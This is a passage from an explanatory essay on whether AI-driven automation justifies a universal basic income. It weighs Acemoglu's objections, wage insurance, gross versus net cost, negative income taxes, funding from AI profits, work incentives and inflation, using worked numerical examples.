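Acemoglu's deepest worry is about status. He told Varoufakis that a UBI could cement a "two-tiered society", with a small group who produce and a majority who seem dispensable. On The Weekly Show he extended this worry to dividends, if people received them instead of working. Stewart answered that America already has two tiers, and Acemoglu said it would get worse. Autor mentioned Norway, whose people collectively own a fund worth about twice the country's annual output and seem to be doing fine. Acemoglu replied that Norwegians also work. He accepts shared ownership as an addition to a functioning labour market, so he objects to people living on what others produce, whatever form the payment takes.

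### How much would people miss work?

Acemoglu and Johnson cite studies in which people feel better when they work than when they only receive transfers, and would give up a considerable amount of money to keep working. These findings are a reason to care whether jobs exist, but a weak reason to oppose a UBI while they do, because people who value their jobs could keep them and receive the payment too.

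These findings also don't show whether people would prefer a guaranteed job to a guaranteed income. Someone who likes their job may not like the one a government finds for them. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) says the amount of meaning people get from work varies greatly, both between workers and over time, and warns that the choice between a UBI and a job guarantee depends heavily on what policymakers assume about this. Korinek and Juelfs (2022) conjecture that in the long run society would do better to find other ways of providing the benefits besides pay that people now get from work. Unemployment may also hurt more when most of your neighbours have jobs than when few do.

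Acemoglu and Johnson say less about people who would like to work fewer hours. Their notes quote John Maynard Keynes, who in 1930 imagined a fifteen-hour week, but shorter hours are not among their main proposals. If AI doubled what a person produced in an hour and hourly pay doubled too, 20 hours would earn what 40 had earned before. People could then take some of the gain from automation as free time, and no one would need to invent new tasks to fill the other 20 hours.

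Workers can afford that free time only if their hourly pay rises or they have another income. A UBI of $12,000 a year would replace the pre-tax pay from 480 hours of work at $25 an hour, or twelve full-time weeks. So the case for free time supports both a UBI and the higher wages that Acemoglu and Johnson want.

### Wage insurance

Autor and Acemoglu both support wage insurance for people who lose good jobs in the meantime. It pays people who take a new job at lower pay. In an example Autor gave on The Weekly Show, someone who earned $25 an hour in manufacturing can find only a $15 job and thinks it beneath them. The government pays half the difference, so they receive $20 an hour while they look for something better.

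Autor described payments of up to $8,000, for up to two years. At $5 an hour, a full-time worker would be due $10,000 in a 2,000-hour year, more than the limit. If the $8,000 has to cover both years, it runs out in less than ten months. If it renews each year, the worker averages $19 an hour.

According to Autor, an earlier US wage insurance programme got people back to work sooner and paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher payroll tax revenue. He wants a larger trial before expanding it. He calls wage insurance a "no regrets" policy because it would be useful even if AI displaced few workers. It would be less useful in the scenario UBI supporters fear most, since it pays nothing to people who cannot find a job at any wage. It also excludes new graduates, who have no previous wage to insure.

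## Would a basic income cost too much, discourage work or raise prices?

Most economists who object to a UBI because of its cost or its effect on work or inflation would do so even without AI. The strength of each objection depends mostly on how the UBI is funded.

### Gross cost and net cost

In 2019 the United States had 327 million people, so giving each of them $1,000 a month would have cost about $3.9 trillion a year. Acemoglu rounded this to $4 trillion, which was close to the federal budget for 2018. He wrote that federal tax revenue would have to double unless there were major savings elsewhere.

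The cost has grown since then. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, put the cost of paying each person $15,000 a year at more than $5 trillion. That is nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest. Because prices have risen by more than a quarter since 2019, $15,000 now buys roughly what Acemoglu's $12,000 bought then. The payment is slightly below the poverty line for a single person.

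In *UBI*, a reply to Acemoglu, the philosopher Michael Howard objects that $4 trillion is the gross cost, the sum of all the payments. The net cost is the money that moves between people after each person's payment is offset against the tax they pay to fund it. Howard says the net cost could be as little as a sixth of the gross cost, or about $650 billion, depending on the tax.

Three adults who earn $0, $3,000 and $9,000 a month can illustrate the difference. The government gives each of them $1,000 a month and raises the money with a flat 25% tax on earnings.

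| Monthly earnings | Tax | UBI | Gain or loss | Final income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $1,000 | +$1,000 | $1,000 |
| $3,000 | $750 | $1,000 | +$250 | $3,250 |
| $9,000 | $2,250 | $1,000 | −$1,250 | $7,750 |

The government pays out $3,000, but only $1,250 moves from one person to another. If the highest and lowest earners are a couple who share their money, $250 leaves their household, a twelfth of the gross cost. So Howard's figure of one-sixth is plausible for a country where many people share a home with someone who earns more or less than they do.

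But the gross cost still matters, because it determines the tax rate. Everyone in the example keeps only 75 cents of each extra dollar they earn, whether the net cost is $1,250 or $250. Howard's reply therefore doesn't answer Acemoglu's complaint that the taxes would discourage work and investment. In the United States, raising another $5 trillion, about a sixth of GDP, would take total taxes from about a quarter of GDP to about two-fifths, close to what France collects.

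A government could help pay for a UBI by scrapping other benefits, but many poor people would be worse off. Dynan and colleagues cite work by Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein, who found that a UBI would send a much larger share of transfers to childless, non-elderly, non-disabled households than existing programmes do. The average Social Security pension is more than $22,500 a year, so a typical pensioner who got a $15,000 UBI instead would lose at least $7,500. Acemoglu calls sacrificing all other programmes a terrible idea. Howard agrees, and says that only the most conservative versions of a UBI require it.

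### Is a negative income tax cheaper?

Suppose the government instead offers the same three people a negative income tax with a $1,000 guarantee and a 25% rate. The person with no earnings gets $1,000. The payment shrinks by 25 cents for each dollar earned, so the person who earns $3,000 gets $250. The payment reaches zero at $4,000 of earnings, and the person who earns $9,000 pays 25% of the $5,000 above that, which is $1,250.

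All three end up with the same income as under the UBI, and each still keeps 75 cents of every extra dollar. The only difference is that the government pays out $1,250 instead of $3,000, so it makes little sense to call one scheme unaffordable and the other sensible.

Acemoglu preferred what he called a negative income tax, which he said would cost a "mere fraction" of a UBI. But the scheme he described pays only people with incomes below $1,000 a month. If the guarantee is also $1,000, the payment has to fall by a dollar for every dollar earned. Because this top-up withdraws the money faster than the negative income tax, it costs less, just $1,000 in the example, but it gives people on low pay no financial reason to work. Someone who goes from no job to a part-time job paying $800 still ends up with $1,000, compared with $1,600 under the negative income tax.

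A UBI and an equivalent negative income tax differ in practice. Howard expects a UBI to reach more of the people eligible for it, because nobody has to prove that their income is low. UBI payments also arrive every month, while negative income tax payments may arrive at the end of the year unless the government pays in advance.

Acemoglu and Howard also disagree about whether a UBI would be popular. Acemoglu thinks voters like programmes that pay only people in need, such as unemployment insurance. Howard replies that Americans dislike "welfare" but love Social Security and Medicare, which nearly everyone eventually gets. Dynan and colleagues say those two programmes are also popular because people feel they have earned the benefits by working. If that is the main reason, a UBI might be less popular than Howard hopes.

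*Economic Policy for AGI*, a paper from Google DeepMind, one of the companies trying to build AGI, uses an automated evaluation with multiple agents to compare 24 policies in futures that range from mild disruption to an economy without human labour. It recommends a "least regret" strategy, meaning one that should turn out reasonably well in any of these futures, built around a negative income tax. In an essay with the same title, Jacobs and Imas (2026), two economists at the company, evaluate eleven policies by their effects on people's welfare and agency, their feasibility and how well they would hold up in different scenarios.

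A negative income tax suits that approach because it pays out little while most people have good jobs and automatically pays more as they lose them. A UBI with a matching tax has the same effect, since people who lose their earnings stop paying the tax but keep the payment. Any argument for choosing the negative income tax over a UBI must therefore be about administration or politics.

### Could AI pay for it?

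If AI shrinks the wage-tax base, as Korinek and Lockwood describe, either scheme would run short of money. If AI takes over the $9,000 job in the example, the 25% tax on earnings would raise only $750, while the UBI would still cost $3,000. If the $9,000 goes to the machine's owner as profit instead, taxing it at 25% would raise the missing $2,250, but governments tend to tax capital more lightly than wages.

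Dynan and colleagues estimate how AI could affect US public debt, depending on how much it raises growth and who gets the extra income. Official projections have debt rising from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in thirty years. In one scenario, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, and the richest fifth of people get all of the extra income, as a mixture of wages and profits. Debt ends up 49 percentage points lower than projected. In another, AI adds a full point a year, which makes GDP 35% higher after thirty years, but all the extra income goes to rich owners of capital, and debt is still only 49 points lower.

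Growth is twice as fast in the second case, but the budget improves no more than in the first, because Dynan and colleagues assume a tax rate of 15% on the new capital income, compared with 25.9% on the top fifth's income in general. At the higher rate, debt would be 94 points lower. Even the smaller improvement may not happen, because much of it comes from assuming that pensions, defence and other spending will grow more slowly than the economy. Congress has usually kept most types of spending outside pensions and health care roughly in line with GDP.

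These sums are small compared with the cost of a UBI. Giving everyone $15,000 a year would cost about a sixth of GDP annually, so 49% of GDP would fund it for about three years. AI-driven growth of this size would therefore not fund a UBI without new taxes.

Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, is much more optimistic. He calculates how productive AI would have to be for its profits to fund $12,000 a year for every American adult, or about 11% of GDP, without new taxes or new jobs. He assumes that machines can do 42% of tasks and that the government collects 14.5% of the income from automated production, roughly the effective rate of federal corporate tax. Running costs take half of that income or slightly more. On these assumptions, AI would have to be five to six times as productive as earlier automation. Nayebi expects AI to reach that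 level by about 2028 if its capability doubles every year, and by about 2052 if it doubles every ten years.

The assumptions are inconsistent, though. If costs take half of the income from automated production and the government gets 14.5% of the rest, it receives 7.25% of that income. Even if automated production earned the whole of GDP, this would be 7.25% of GDP, less than the 11% the UBI costs, so no improvement in AI could close the gap.

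In Nayebi's other main case, the government's share rises to a third, and AI needs to be only about three times as productive as earlier automation. The government then receives a sixth of the income from automated production, so it can pay for the UBI once that income reaches two-thirds of GDP. This is possible in principle, but the government would have to more than double its share, and a huge share of income would have to shift away from workers.

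Nayebi also finds that a UBI is easier to fund if a few AI companies dominate the market, because they make larger profits. But those profits come from charging higher prices, including to the people who receive the UBI.

The columnist Matt Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, doubts that such profits will appear at all. A service called OpenRouter lets customers switch easily among about 650 language models, many of which they can run for free on their own computers. Competition can still pass the gains from AI on to customers as lower prices, and a government can tax those gains by taxing what people earn or spend. Bruenig thinks ordinary taxes and a generous welfare state can deal with whatever inequality AI causes.

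### Would people work less?

A UBI can reduce work because the payment lets people afford to work fewer hours and the tax reduces what they keep from each extra hour. But the person on $9,000 in the example also has a reason to work more, because they are $1,250 poorer overall, even though they keep only three-quarters of any extra pay.

Replacing a top-up with a UBI could encourage people who already receive benefits to work because, as Howard notes, workers don't lose a UBI when they take a job.

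A large American experiment tested the effect of the payment alone. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues ran it for OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped fund, and reported the results in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024). They randomly chose 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years. Another 2,000 people received $50 a month for comparison.

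The larger payments reduced the share of people in the labour force by 2 percentage points and the working week by about 1.3 hours. Recipients got $11,400 a year more in payments than the comparison group and had about $1,500 a year less in other income, so they gave up about 13 cents of other income for each extra dollar. In a later revision of the paper, the drop in participation was 3.9 points and the drop in other income was about $2,000. In both versions, most of the money added to recipients' income instead of replacing their wages.

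People spent most of the extra time on leisure, and the researchers found no improvement in the quality of their jobs. This doesn't support Howard and Varoufakis, who expect a UBI to help workers bargain for better conditions, but the experiment couldn't test their claim fully. An employer has little reason to improve a job because one applicant has another $1,000 a month, but might have more reason if every applicant did.

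Most of the cash payments researchers had studied by 2019 were small or made long ago, the economists Melissa Kearney and Magne Mogstad wrote that year, in work cited by Dynan and colleagues. They doubted that the results would carry over to a large UBI. OpenResearch's payments were recent and fairly large, but they lasted only three years, and recipients paid no new tax to fund them. Few people would give up a career for three years of income, but more might if the payments were permanent.

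Diego Daruich and Raquel Fernández modeled a UBI in the US economy in *Universal Basic Income: A Dynamic Assessment* (2024). In their model, every household receives a permanent payment at about the poverty line, funded by higher taxes. Those taxes make education less worthwhile, so people acquire fewer skills, earn less and pay less tax, and the government has to raise tax rates again. Most adults in the model, especially older workers without degrees, would still vote for the UBI, because they get the payments and have already finished their education. Future generations would be better off without it.

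Daruich and Fernández also model automation as a higher risk of being out of work. A UBI then becomes more attractive, at least as a temporary measure for people too old to retrain. Other models have reached different conclusions about a UBI, according to Dynan and colleagues, and all of them depend on assumptions about how people respond to taxes they have never faced.

Neither the experiment nor the model shows what would happen if jobs became scarce. If 100 people want 100 jobs and five of them stop working because of a UBI, employers have five vacancies and the economy produces less. If there are only 90 jobs, employers can still fill every job after those five people leave, and unemployment falls from ten people to five. The participants in the OpenResearch experiment were mostly choosing whether to work in an economy where employers still wanted workers. In Daruich and Fernández's model,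 more education helps future workers earn a living, but it would help much less if AI could do most skilled work.

Dynan and colleagues suggest that governments might not worry much about people working less if there were a permanent shortage of jobs. They might even encourage it, by lowering the retirement age or promoting shorter working weeks. One motive for creating Social Security in the 1930s was to persuade older workers to leave their jobs to younger ones. Encouraging people to work less helps the unemployed only if they can do the jobs that others leave. A displaced office worker can't immediately replace a nurse who retires early, and a UBI gives both of them the same encouragement to stop working.

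### Would prices rise?

*Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment* (2026), by Kevin Corinth (American Enterprise Institute) and Joshua Bandoch, warns that a UBI would reignite inflation. Elon Musk, by contrast, argues that AI will produce so much that federal cheques won't cause inflation.

If taxes fund the payments, there is little reason to expect lasting inflation. The three people in the example have $12,000 between them both before and after the UBI. Spending may rise a little, because poorer people usually save less. If the highest earner would have saved a fifth of the $1,250 and the other two spend all of it, total spending rises by $250, or about 2%. A consumption tax would also raise shop prices when it was introduced. With a 20% tax, a $1,000 UBI would buy only about $833 worth of goods at the old prices, but prices need not keep rising after that.

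Creating new money is riskier. Suppose people spend $100 a year on 100 goods at $1 each. The government creates and hands out another $20, and people spend it. The price stays at $1 if AI raises output to 120 goods, but rises to about $1.14 if output reaches only 105. Musk is therefore right that enough extra output would prevent inflation.

However, creating $5 trillion for a UBI would increase the US money supply by about 23% in the first year, since Americans hold roughly $22 trillion in cash, bank deposits and similar assets. If people spent each dollar as often as before, output would also have to grow by about 23% that year to keep prices stable. In the fastest scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, AI adds 35% to GDP over thirty years. These figures support Acemoglu's view over Varoufakis's on paying for a UBI with new money.

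Some new money might do little harm if people are spending too little to buy everything the economy can produce. Dynan and colleagues point out that AI could keep spending that low if most of the gains go to rich people, who save a large part of their income. Extra payments could then put idle workers and machines to use instead of raising prices. But this justifies only enough new money to make up the shortfall in spending, which could be far less than a full UBI would cost.

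AI also can't increase the supply of everything people buy. Suppose people spend $70 on 70 manufactured goods and $30 on renting 30 homes. The government adds $50 of new money, and AI doubles the supply of manufactured goods to 140, but there is no land for more homes. If people still spend 70% of their money on goods and 30% on rent, the price of a manufactured good falls from $1 to 75 cents and the rent on a home rises from $1 to $1.50. What people used to buy for $100 now costs $97.50, so prices have not risen on average. But a poor person who spent half their income on rent would need 12.5% more money to buy the same things as before.

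A tax-funded UBI could also raise rents if it moved money to people who wanted to spend it on housing in places where builders couldn't add homes. Landlords would then collect part of the payment. The effect might be smaller because people with a secure income could move somewhere cheaper, and planning rules often limit housing more than a lack of land does. A tax on land values could recover some of the landlords' gain.
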